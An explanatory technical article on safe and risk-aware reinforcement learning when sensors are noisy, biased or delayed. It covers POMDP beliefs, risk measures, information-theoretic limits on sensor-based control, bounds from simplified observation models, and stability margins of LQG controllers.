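# Risk-aware reinforcement learning under imperfect sensing: how the sensing model affects the safety of learned policies

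## Sensing, belief, risk and safety margins: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine to make decisions by trial and error. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action) to collect as much reward as possible. Ordinary RL aims for a high average reward. Risk-aware RL also accounts for how severe bad outcomes are, which matters when a policy steers a vehicle, moves a robot arm or doses insulin.

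Such a policy acts on camera images, range measurements or glucose readings, which can be wrong, missing or late, rather than on the true state of the world. Its safety therefore depends on its sensors and on what the designer assumed about them, because those assumptions go into the training, the planning and the checks at run time. The vocabulary for stating this exactly comes from decision theory, statistics and control engineering, where the same word sometimes has different meanings.

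### A decision problem with a hidden state

The standard description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and researchers in operations research and later in artificial intelligence developed it further. In the form that Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give for robots, a POMDP consists of:

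- a set of states s, which cover everything relevant about the world and the robot itself;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations o;
- observation probabilities Z(o | s′, a), the chance of receiving o when action a has led to s′;
- a reward R(s, a).

The last two parts of the definition are a starting distribution over states and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

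At each time step the agent picks an action, the hidden state changes according to T, and the agent receives an observation drawn according to Z. Its policy may use the whole history of actions and observations. The usual objective is the expected discounted reward, the average of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … over all random outcomes. If the observation always equals the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

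### How readings go wrong

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, put several kinds of error into one measurement equation:

y = Cᵢx + Dᵢw + Eᵢv

Here x is the true quantity, y is the reading, w is random Gaussian noise, and v is a bias of limited size that changes slowly. The index i jumps at random between modes such as normal operation, occlusion and sensor failure, and each mode has its own C, D and E. Noise and bias respond differently to averaging. If a range sensor has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, averaging 100 readings of a fixed object reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 metres, but a bias of half a metre stays the same.

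A perception system can also miss real objects or report phantom ones. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a framework for testing driving systems with artificial perception errors, distinguishes a missed detection, where the system overlooks a single object, from a blind region, where it fails to observe a whole area, for instance because of how the sensor is mounted. Missed detections are usually more likely in some places than others. In the noise model of *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026), for example, the chance of detecting an unoccluded road user depends on its distance from the vehicle.

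Delay makes the problem a POMDP even when every reading is perfectly accurate. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) model delay as a policy that chooses its action at time t from the state at time t − τ, while the reward and the next state depend on the state at time t. If a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds puts its measured position 4 metres behind its actual position.

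All of these describe the form of an error, and one form can have many causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts camera, LiDAR and radar faults by origin, into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. It also distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults. This affects the mathematics because the observation probabilities in a POMDP depend only on the new state and the last action, so an error that persists, such as a bias or mud on a lens, has to become part of the hidden state. Similarly, with a fixed delay, the state must also include the actions taken since the last observed state. For random delays, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) adds a buffer of readings still in transit, which makes the number of states and observations grow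 exponentially.

### The sensor and the model of the sensor

The observation probabilities Z can be those of the real sensor in the place where it operates or those the designer assumed, which are called the sensing model. Much of the literature on guarantees concerns the difference between the two. A sensing model may be a table of error rates, a noise term in an equation, or the way a simulator generates images. A policy trained in that simulator depends on its sensing model even if nobody wrote the model down.

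Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two ways the versions can differ. First, a new policy may take the vehicle into states that were rare in the test data. This changes the detector's overall error rate but not its error rate in each state, so a sensing model with a separate rate for each state remains valid. The second, deployment shift, is worse because it changes the rates within each state. Some mismatch in these rates is unavoidable when they are estimated from a finite sample. If a detector misses 2 of 20 test obstacles, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval (by the Clopper–Pearson method, which Scarbro and Mangal use) runs from about 1% to 32%.

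Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, start from a finished policy and compute how far the real observation probabilities can deviate from the assumed ones before the policy's expected reward drops below a set threshold. They distinguish deviations that stay the same over time, such as those from a miscalibrated camera, from deviations that can change with the history of the run. The second case allows for an adversary who exploits the policy's memory.

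### Belief, and a detector that is right 90% of the time

Given a sensing model, the agent can condense its history into a belief, the probability distribution over states given all observations and actions so far. Bayes' rule gives the update after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts where the system has moved. The factor Z raises the weight of states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the total probability of o makes the new weights add up to one. For an agent that maximises expected reward, the belief contains everything useful in the history.

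A vehicle approaches a stretch of road that has a 10% chance of containing an obstacle. Its detector outputs either "obstacle" or "clear" and is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is an obstacle. (Overall accuracy would not be enough to describe the detector, because one that always outputs "clear" would also be right 90% of the time on such roads.) Out of 1,000 approaches, 100 have an obstacle, and the detector outputs "clear" on 10 of those and on 810 of the other 900. So 10 of 820 "clear" readings are wrong, and the chance of an obstacle after "clear" is 1.2%. For a detector that is right 70% of the time in both cases, 30 of 660 "clear" readings are wrong, and the chance is 4.5%. Under a rule that allows at most 2% risk, only the vehicle with the better detector may proceed after a "clear" reading.

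The vehicle with the weaker detector could take a second reading. If the errors in the two readings are independent, both readings are "clear" on 9 of the roads with an obstacle and 441 of the free ones, so the risk falls to 9 in 450, or 2.0%, just within the rule. However, the vehicle then proceeds on only 450 roads out of 1,000, compared with 820 for the vehicle with the better detector. If the errors always coincide, the second reading adds nothing and the risk stays at 4.5%. If the second reading repeats the first in 10% of cases and is otherwise independent, the risk is 2.4%, which still breaks the rule. Mud on a lens produces this kind of partial dependence. The same applies to readings from several detectors, so *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025), which concerns attacks on computer systems, includes the correlations among detector outputs in the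 observation model.

Now suppose the vehicle carries the weaker detector but computes its belief with the error rates of the better one. After a single "clear" reading, the computed risk is 1.2%, so the check passes and the vehicle drives on, but the real risk is 4.5%. One reading can't reveal the mistake. Someone who kept count over many trips could notice that the detector reports "clear" on 66% of roads instead of the 82% the sensing model predicts, provided the share of roads with obstacles had not also changed.

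Errors of this kind can also build up from one update to the next. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the expected distance between the computed belief and the correct one by a one-step mismatch multiplied by (1 − cᵗ)/(1 − c), where c measures how slowly old errors fade. Over many updates, this multiplier rises towards 2 if c is 0.5 and towards 10 if c is 0.9. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) similarly shows that, under regularity conditions, errors in the model and the starting belief cause only a bounded loss in control performance, with the bound depending on the size of those errors. Both results are reassuring only when the mismatch is small, and neither provides a way to check whether it is.

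A policy can also take actions to gain information. In the Tiger problem, the running example used by Lauri and colleagues, an agent faces two doors. Opening one gives a treasure with a reward of 10, and opening the other releases a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the more promising door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second, independent result agrees with the first, the probability that this door hides the treasure rises to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7, so listening again can be worth the penalty. Similarly, a car that slows down before a junction to see what the pedestrians will do loses some time but gains information.

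### How learned policies handle partial observation

Computing an explicit belief requires transition and observation probabilities, and nobody knows these exactly for a camera in traffic. RL practitioners therefore often replace the belief with a learned or crude substitute.

A recurrent neural network carries an internal memory from step to step, and training shapes what the memory retains. Alternatively, the policy can receive a stack of recent readings and actions. For a fixed delay, López and Cruz compare two methods. One stacks the actions taken since the last visible state, and the other uses a forward model, a separate network that predicts the present state from the old one and those actions. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compress a window of recent history and train a network to predict,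 for each candidate action, whether a safety violation will soon follow. In their simulated insulin-dosing task, this method took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for a planner that maintained a belief.

With an explicit belief, the sensing model is a table that an engineer can inspect and replace. A policy that uses a memory network or a window instead learns the error pattern of the sensor that produced its training data, so changing the assumed sensor errors requires retraining. A window also excludes observations older than its length, which is a problem if the pedestrian stepped behind the van just before the window began. Memory alone does not guarantee safety either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out that recurrent policies can perform very well on average without being safe during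 or after learning.

### Ways of asking for safety

Carr and colleagues list three approaches to safe RL. The designer can build penalties into the reward, add a second cost function with a limit, or use a shield to block unsafe actions at run time. The designer's choice of safety requirement matters as much as the method used to enforce it.

The most common safety constraint requires a policy to keep its expected, or average, constraint cost below a limit d. The constraint cost is a score, separate from the reward, that counts violations. Training typically penalizes violations and increases the penalty for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a violation. Two policies can have the same expected cost but very different probabilities of a violation. For example, a policy that commits one violation in every run and a policy that commits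 ten violations in one run out of ten and none in the other nine both have an expected cost of 1, but the probability of a violation in a given run is 100% for the first policy and 10% for the second.

A chance constraint can limit the risk of a single decision or the risk over many decisions. The 2% rule in the detector example applies to a single decision. A vehicle that takes the full 2% risk at 50 independent decisions has a 64% chance of at least one collision. Carr and colleagues use a stricter rule, which requires the probability of ever reaching a bad state to be zero. No number of "clear" readings from the detector above would satisfy this rule, because each has some chance of being wrong.

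Both kinds of limit ignore part of the severity of outcomes. Risk-sensitive objectives take it in directly, and two of them recur in the literature. Exponential utility scores a random loss L as

(1/λ) · ln E[exp(λL)]

with λ greater than zero. For small λ this is close to the mean plus λ/2 times the variance; as λ grows, the worst outcomes dominate. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. (Some authors name the level by its complement, so that "95% CVaR" also means the mean of the worst 5%.)

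Suppose a fast delivery policy loses nothing in 90 out of 100 runs, 10 units in 8 runs and 50 units in 2. A slow policy loses 3 units every time.

| Criterion | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.8 | 3 |
| Probability of losing 10 or more | 10% | 0% |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.01 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.1 | 14.1 | 3 |
| CVaR at 10% | 18 | 3 |
| CVaR at 5% | 26 | 3 |

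The fast policy's CVaR at 5% is the average of its five worst runs, two with a loss of 50 and three with a loss of 10. The fast policy is better by the mean and the mild exponential utility, and the slow policy is better by the other measures. If the two worst runs lost 500 units each instead of 50, the probability of losing 10 or more would still be 10%, but CVaR at 10% would rise from 18 to 108. CVaR is computed here on the total loss of a run, and applying it at every step instead would give a different objective.

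A risk-averse agent usually needs to track its past losses as well as its belief about the state. If the agent optimizes the average outcome, past losses are a constant and cannot affect the next decision. Under most other criteria they can. For example, an agent that must not lose more than 50 units should act differently after losing 45 than after losing none, even if its belief is the same. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, note that with a general utility function the agent needs to track its accumulated cost even when it can see the true state, and that for risk measures the belief alone does not appear to be enough once the state is hidden. Exponential utility is an exception because a modified version of the belief is enough, which partly explains why most work on risk under partial observation has used it.

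Risk aversion by itself does not correct a wrong sensing model either. Suppose that hitting the obstacle incurs a loss of 100 and that the vehicle proceeds after one "clear". CVaR at the 5% level is 24 when calculated with the better detector's error rates, but the true value is 91 if the vehicle has the weaker detector. At the 1% level, CVaR is 100 with either detector, so confusing the two no longer changes the result, but CVaR also can't be used to tell a good detector from a poor one.

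### Three meanings of "safety margin"

Roboticists usually use "safety margin" to mean clearance, the physical distance kept from an obstacle or an unsafe region. In constrained RL the term can refer to constraint slack, the gap between a policy's constraint cost and its limit. A policy with an average cost of 20 under a limit of 25 has a slack of 5. Control engineers mean the stability margin, which is how far the gain or phase of a feedback loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. This loop is the closed loop, the full cycle in which readings cause actions and actions change the next readings. Delay reduces the phase margin. A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) at a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second tolerates an extra delay of 0.785/5, or about 0.16 seconds. Gain and phase margins belong to linear loops, so for a neural-network policy they describe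 at most its behaviour near one operating point.

Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. A loop with a generous stability margin can steadily hold a car on a line that a biased sensor has put half a metre too close to the wall. A robot can be five metres from anything solid while its controller is on the edge of oscillation. Constraint slack is an average over runs, so clearance can still fall to zero in a few of them. If the average comes from a simulator, the slack also depends on the simulator's sensing model and may be absent on the road. Within control theory, the word "stable" also covers different properties. Yan and colleagues prove that the mean squared tracking error of their vehicle model eventually stays below a bound despite noise, bias and switching. This bound is not a gain or phase margin, and it does not establish how close the vehicle comes to the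 car in front in the worst case.

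## Proofs of what a sensor allows any policy to achieve

If two situations call for different actions but produce the same sensor readings, no policy can act correctly in both. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, used this idea to derive a numerical upper limit on the expected reward of any policy that uses a given sensor. One of their motivating examples is the dispute over whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone. Such a limit could show that a camera-only car cannot reduce its collision rate below some level, whatever software it runs.

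### The limit for a single decision

For a task with one decision and a reward between 0 and 1, the limit depends on the mutual information I between the reading and the state, and on R⊥, the best expected reward without sensing. I is the average of ln[Z(o | s) / P(o)] over all states and readings. It is zero if the reading is independent of the state and grows as the reading reveals more about the state. A robot gets R⊥ by always taking the action with the highest expected reward across all states.

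To combine them, Majumdar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, it is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The limit is the largest p for which d(p, R⊥) is at most I. They call the operation that finds this p an inverse because it starts from a permitted difference and gives a probability. They call the result the task-relevant information potential of the sensor.

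The proof that no policy can do better compares the real sensor with a scrambled one that gives each reading just as often, but independently of the state. A policy that receives scrambled readings has no information about the state, so it earns at most R⊥. The mutual information I is the divergence between the joint distributions of states and readings under the two sensors, and no processing of the readings can increase it. I therefore limits how far the reward with the real sensor can exceed R⊥. The argument doesn't depend on the policy's form or training, so the limit applies equally to a hand-written rule and a large neural network.

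Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right path with equal probability, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for taking the free one. Without sensing, its average reward is 0.5. A detector that is right 90% of the time provides 0.368 nats of information (units based on natural logarithms). The largest p with d(p, 0.5) ≤ 0.368 is 0.9, which is exactly the robot's average reward if it trusts the detector.

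The limit can also be well above what any policy can achieve. If the obstacle is on the left 90% of the time, always going right earns 0.9. The same detector now provides 0.146 nats of information, enough to raise the limit to 1. But the best achievable reward is still 0.9, because even when the detector reports an obstacle on the right, the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, so the robot gains nothing by going left instead.

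### Several steps, and the lava problem

For a task with H steps, the calculation runs backwards from the last step. At step t, for each possible sequence of earlier actions, it takes the distribution of states that those actions would produce without feedback and computes the information Iₜ that a reading would carry there. With n = H − t steps remaining, the limit on the reward still to come is

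Bₜ = n · D⁻¹( (1/n) · maxₐ { E[rₜ] + Bₜ₊₁ } | Iₜ )

where D⁻¹(q | I) is the inverse from the single-step case. The expression in curly brackets adds the expected reward of the next action to the limit already found for the later steps. Dividing by n brings it into the range from 0 to 1, where the inverse applies, and multiplying by n undoes this afterwards. B₀ is the limit for the whole task, and it covers policies that use every reading received so far.

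Majumdar and colleagues tested this on the lava problem, a standard small POMDP. Five states lie in a row: state 1, state 2, the goal, state 4 and the lava. The robot starts in one of the four safe states with equal probability and moves left or right. Moving left from state 1 has no effect, and a robot that reaches the goal or the lava stays there. At each of five steps, the robot earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. Its sensor reports the correct state with probability p and otherwise one of the four wrong states at random.

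The sequence left, right, right leads to the goal from every starting state. The following table compares its total reward with that of a robot that always knows where it is.

| Starting state | Left, right, right | Perfect sensing |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| State 2 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 5 | 5 |
| State 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Average | 3.425 | 4.1 |

Going right immediately would average only 3.1, because a robot in state 4 would fall into the lava. The detour to the left avoids this without any sensing. At p = 1/5 the sensor's reports are pure chance, and Majumdar and colleagues obtain a limit of 3.5, slightly above the 3.425 that the fixed sequence earns. (With zero information the inverse leaves the reward without sensing unchanged, so exact arithmetic would give 3.425. The excess presumably comes from the numerical solver.)

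Even a perfect sensor can thus add only 0.675 to the average reward here. A sensor's accuracy alone does not determine how much it contributes to reward or safety, and this figure depends on the left end of the row being harmless. If a second pool of lava replaces state 1 and the robot starts in one of the three remaining safe states, the best fixed sequence averages 3.07 and perfect sensing averages 4.4, so a perfect sensor adds 1.33, about twice as much.

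Other measures of difference can replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and since every resulting limit is valid, one can use the lowest. Total variation gave the lowest limits for inaccurate lava sensors, and Neyman's χ² gave the lowest for more accurate ones. Computing a limit took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for solving the POMDP.

### Comparing depth sensors

In the most realistic example, a simulated robot must get past six cylindrical obstacles whose centres lie at random positions in a strip 0.9 to 1.1 metres ahead. The robot takes one reading from a depth sensor and picks one of ten fixed manoeuvres. It receives a reward of 1 if it gets through and 0 if it collides, so its expected reward is the probability of a safe run.

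The sensor measures distance along several rays across a 90-degree field of view. Each ray has a small chance of missing an obstacle, and the reported distances contain Gaussian noise. Because neither the information nor the reward without sensing has a simple formula here, Majumdar and colleagues estimated both from random samples and added a correction for sampling error, so that the limit holds with 95% confidence.

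With five rays, the limit is 0.79, so any policy that uses this sensor must collide in at least 21% of runs on average. A neural network given 50 rays got through in about 86% of runs. This proves that the 50-ray sensor is better for the task, because the network outperforms every possible policy for the five-ray sensor. Testing one trained network per sensor could not have proved this, because a better network for the five-ray sensor might exist.

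The same method ranked sensors with different noise levels and ranges. A network using a sensor with noise of 0.1 metres exceeded the limit for sensors with noise of 0.4 or 0.5 metres, and a network using a sensor with a range of 1.5 metres exceeded the limit for a range of 0.9 metres. But if the better sensor's policy stays below the other sensor's limit, the comparison is inconclusive, because the limit might be higher than any policy can reach or the policy might be poorly trained.

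### What the limit leaves out

The limit is on expected reward, so it applies to safety only if the reward encodes safety. In the obstacle task it does, although a scratch and a wreck both earn 0. In the lava problem, a policy could allow more falls to reach the goal sooner, so a limit of 3.5 on the reward does not limit the number of falls.

The calculation also needs a known sensing model. If the real sensor provides less information than the assumed one, the limit remains valid but is looser than necessary. If it provides more, the limit can be too low, and an engineer might reject a sensor that was good enough. So a pessimistic sensing model, the usual choice for a safety calculation, can make the limit invalid. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensing models to future work.

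Their method also requires a finite set of actions and works through every sequence of them. With ten actions, six steps already give a million sequences. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, removed the restriction to finitely many actions and the requirement that rewards be bounded. They work with costs instead of rewards and prove that the expected cost J of any policy satisfies

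J ≥ min { −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βC)] } − I/β

for every β greater than zero. C is the total cost of a fixed sequence of actions, the minimum is over all such sequences, and I is a cap on the total information in the readings. The expression in brackets is exponential utility with a negative λ, so it gives extra weight to the cheapest outcomes, those in which the fixed sequence happened to suit the circumstances. Sensing allows a policy to bring about such favourable outcomes more often, and the term I/β limits how much it can gain this way.

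The older method computes the information as if the system were uncontrolled. A position reading reveals a lot about an uncontrolled car, which could be almost anywhere, but it adds little when the car is well controlled, because the controller could already assume the car is close to its lane. Pacelli and Theodorou use this difference to tighten their limit. A policy with cost J must keep the state within a certain spread. This caps the information, and that cap implies a lower limit on the cost. The value of J at which the assumed cost equals the implied limit is also a valid limit, and a simple search finds it.

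The first test of the result used a linear system with one state variable, for which the optimal cost is known. The limit reached more than half of the optimal cost when the sensor noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and more than 80% at about 10. Without control, the system's state has a standard deviation of only about 0.32, so a sensor with noise of 2 is close to useless. The limit is thus tightest where sensing makes little difference. In a second test, a simulated car followed a figure of eight using position readings without heading. With low sensor noise of 0.1, the limit was only about 10% of a standard controller's cost. Using the uncontrolled spread instead gave a negative limit, which adds no information because the cost can't be negative.

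### When readings are too poor to learn from

A good policy can be hard to find when the transition and observation probabilities are unknown, and a limit on achievable reward does not measure that difficulty. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a combination lock from earlier work. The system stays in a good state only if the agent takes the one correct action at each step, and a single mistake puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The observations are the same in both states until the final step, when the agent earns a reward of 1 if the state is still good.

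The agent therefore learns from each attempt only whether the whole sequence was right. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, sequences to try. An agent that already knew the right sequence would need no sensor, so the uninformative readings make learning harder but don't limit the achievable reward.

Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call weakly revealing. It applies to the matrix of observation probabilities, which has one column for each state and one row for each observation, and requires the smallest singular value to be at least some α greater than zero. This value measures how close the matrix comes to mapping different inputs to the same output. The condition therefore ensures that no mixture of states produces the same distribution of readings as a mixture of other states.

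For the lava sensor, the smallest singular value is |5p − 1|/4. This is 0.875 for p = 0.9, 0.125 for p = 0.3, and zero for p = 0.2, where the readings are pure chance. At p = 0 the sensor is always wrong, but the value is 0.25 because each reading rules out one state.

Under this condition, Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can find a policy within ε of the best in a number of episodes polynomial in 1/α, 1/ε, and the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. From these, it picks the model whose optimal policy has the highest predicted reward, runs that policy, adds the result to the data and repeats.

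Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable, because one can construct problems in which any algorithm needs a number of episodes at least proportional to 1/α, up to the exponential number needed for the lock. Learning with a barely informative sensor can therefore be slow even if the condition formally holds.

A sensor with fewer possible readings than there are states can't satisfy the condition with single readings. Suppose it always outputs "near" for a near object and "far" for a far one, and outputs either with equal probability for an object in between. A single reading can't distinguish an object in between from one that is equally likely to be near or far. Two readings can if the object is stationary, because they disagree half the time for an object in between and never for a near or far one. Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to conditions on m consecutive readings, but the number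 of episodes needed can then grow exponentially with m, which is unavoidable in the worst case.

The user has to supply α before collecting any data, because the algorithm only considers models that satisfy the condition, so the guarantee depends on a prior assumption about the sensor. The algorithm is also efficient only in the number of episodes it needs. Finding the optimal policy for a known POMDP is already computationally intractable in general, and this algorithm has to do so for many candidate models. In 2022, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi reduced the planning time with a closely related condition, observability, which requires that two different beliefs always lead to sufficiently different distributions of readings. Under this condition, planning takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Researchers are still looking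 for broader conditions, for example in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) and *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026).

The guarantee does not limit accidents during learning either. The algorithm deliberately acts on the most favourable model that the data still allow, which is the opposite of caution. (Researchers have studied the data needs of linear controllers and the performance of risk-averse learners separately.)

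### The loss from a simplified or wrong sensing model

Even a designer with an accurate sensing model may not be able to use it. If the model is a large neural network that predicts camera images, evaluating it thousands of times during each planning step takes too long. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, bound the error from planning with a cheaper model instead. For each state they add up the differences between the observation probabilities of the two models:

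Δ(s) = Σₒ |Z(o | s) − Ẑ(o | s)|

Z is the original model and Ẑ the simplified one. (For continuous readings the sum becomes an integral.) Δ is 0 if the models agree and 2 if they have no reading in common. For a fixed policy, the expected total rewards V and V̂ under the two models then satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ Σᵢ Mᵢ · E[Δ(sᵢ)]

where i runs over future steps and Mᵢ is the largest total reward, positive or negative, that is possible from step i on. Only states the policy is likely to visit contribute much. Two models can disagree completely about fog without any effect on the bound for a policy that stays indoors.

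The two detectors from the road example, right 90% and 70% of the time, have a Δ of 0.4 in both states. Suppose a collision loses 100 units and the vehicle proceeds after one "clear" reading. The bound on the error is then 100 × 0.4 = 40 units. The expected loss per approach is 1 unit with the better detector and 3 with the weaker one, a difference of 2. The bound is much larger because it covers the case in which every disagreement between the models affects a decision with the highest stakes, whereas only 10% of these roads contain an obstacle.

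The bound loosens as the horizon grows. If each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and Δ is the same everywhere, the bound over 15 steps is 120 × Δ. Two total rewards over 15 steps can't differ by more than 30, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.25. For models estimated from data, *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (2018) similarly requires an accuracy that tightens with the square of the number of steps.

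Lev-Yehudi and colleagues compute Δ in advance at many sampled states, so their planner never needs the slower model while it runs. They tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a gate without hitting a wall. Six beacons provide good position readings in one part of the arena, and the two sensing models differ only there. Planning with the simplified model was much faster. They also considered a cautious policy that subtracts the error bound from each action's estimated value. Subtracting the bound tended to steer the agent away from the beacons, where the position readings are most accurate.

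They have two advantages over a designer whose sensing model is wrong. They use the original model to compute the current belief, so planning starts from a correct belief, and they can evaluate Δ because they have both models. The designer can at least use test data to bound Δ. For the detector that missed 2 of 20 obstacles, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate reached 32%, so Δ when there is an obstacle could be as high as 0.44.

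Risk-averse objectives are more sensitive to such errors. Pariente and Indelman (2024), in *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees*, derive bounds for CVaR when the planner uses a model that requires less computation. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes a related theorem about the whole distribution of total rewards. For any threshold, changing the sensing model changes the probability that the total reward falls below it by at most the sum of the expected Δ over all steps.

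If losses lie between 0 and M and these probabilities change by at most η, the mean loss changes by at most ηM, but CVaR at level α can change by up to ηM/α. At the 5% level, this is 20 times as much. In the road example, which reaches this maximum, confusing the two detectors after a "clear" reading changes the mean loss by 3.3 units and CVaR at 5% by 67.

Kraske and colleagues allow every observation probability to change by up to δ and look for the largest δ at which a finished policy still meets its reward threshold. The worst-case reward cannot rise as δ grows, so they can find this value by bisection. The designer then does not need to know the true sensor, only to show that it is within this δ of the assumed one.

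The answer depends on whether the errors may change with the history of the run. In one example, a rover measures the grain size and texture of sand before entering a corridor. The sand is passable only if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose they are large and angular. If the rover measures the size correctly but mistakes the texture for smooth, it drives into impassable sand. If it also mistakes the size for small, it judges the sand impassable and correctly takes the detour. The most harmful texture error rate therefore depends on the earlier size reading, and no fixed rate is the most harmful in both cases. Allowing errors to depend on history gives a δ that is never larger than with fixed error rates, and it can be computed in polynomial rather than possibly exponential time.

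Both versions change only the probabilities of readings that are possible under the assumed model. If the designer assumes that the sensor never reports a phantom obstacle in some state, the tolerance δ does not protect against such a report in that state.

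## Proofs and calculations on stability when the state is not measured directly

A policy can earn the highest expected reward that its sensor allows and yet be close to instability. Control engineers have proved this for one family of POMDPs, where they can calculate the best policy and its stability margins exactly. RL also works on this family, so researchers can compare learned policies with the exact results.

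### The linear quadratic Gaussian problem

In the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, the state x, the action u and the reading y are lists of numbers that follow two linear equations:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ

A describes how the system moves, B describes how it responds to actions, and C determines which parts of the state the sensor measures. The process noise w represents disturbances such as gusts of wind, and v is the sensor noise. Both are Gaussian and independent from step to step. In POMDP notation, T is therefore a Gaussian distribution around Ax + Bu, and Z is one around Cx. The penalty at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q weights deviation from the target state (zero) and R weights control effort. The aim is to minimise the average penalty over a long run.

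Most POMDPs are intractable, but this one has an exact solution. The belief is always Gaussian, and a Kalman filter updates its mean x̂ by

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Ax̂ₜ + Buₜ + L(yₜ − Cx̂ₜ)

The first two terms predict the next state. The last term corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected readings. The optimal action is u = −Kx̂, where K is the gain that would be optimal if the sensor measured the whole state perfectly. That simpler problem is called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). An engineer can therefore design the filter and the controller separately, and the combination is still optimal.

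### Guaranteed margins, and how a filter removes them

The LQR controller has large guaranteed stability margins in continuous time. According to *Re* (Postlethwaite, 2000), an emailed answer to a question about these controllers, the loop remains stable if its gain rises by any factor or falls by up to half, or if its phase shifts by up to 60 degrees.

These numbers follow from a geometric property. At each frequency, one trip around the loop multiplies a signal by a complex number, and with the usual sign convention the loop is on the verge of instability when this number is −1. Optimality keeps the number at least 1 away from −1. If the gain changes by a factor m, instability requires the original number to be −1/m, but for every m above 1/2 that point is less than 1 away from −1. The same argument gives the phase margin, because points on the unit circle less than 60 degrees from −1 are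 also less than 1 away from it.

A digital controller acts only at intervals, and its margins approach these values as the sampling rate rises. At a fixed rate, there is no general guarantee on the margins. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sampled system with a fully measured state in which increasing the gain by a fraction 2√σ is enough to make the loop unstable. Here σ is the penalty on control effort, so for σ = 0.0001 a 2% increase is enough.

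With a Kalman filter in the loop, even continuous-time control has no guaranteed margins. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, proved this with a counterexample, and his abstract reads in full: "There are none." The system has two state variables, is unstable without control, and has a sensor that measures only the first variable. Let q be the penalty on the state and σ now the strength of the process noise. The optimal control gain is then proportional to f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the optimal filter gain to d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real system responds to actions m times as strongly as the designer assumed, stability requires

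1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both f and d are at least 4, so no choice of q and σ allows the gain to rise by more than 1/16, or 6.25%. For q = σ = 1000, it can rise by only about 0.09%, and the permitted increase shrinks towards zero as q or σ grows further. Here a low penalty on control effort and a high assumed process noise both make the design more sensitive, although engineers at the time often thought they would make it less so.

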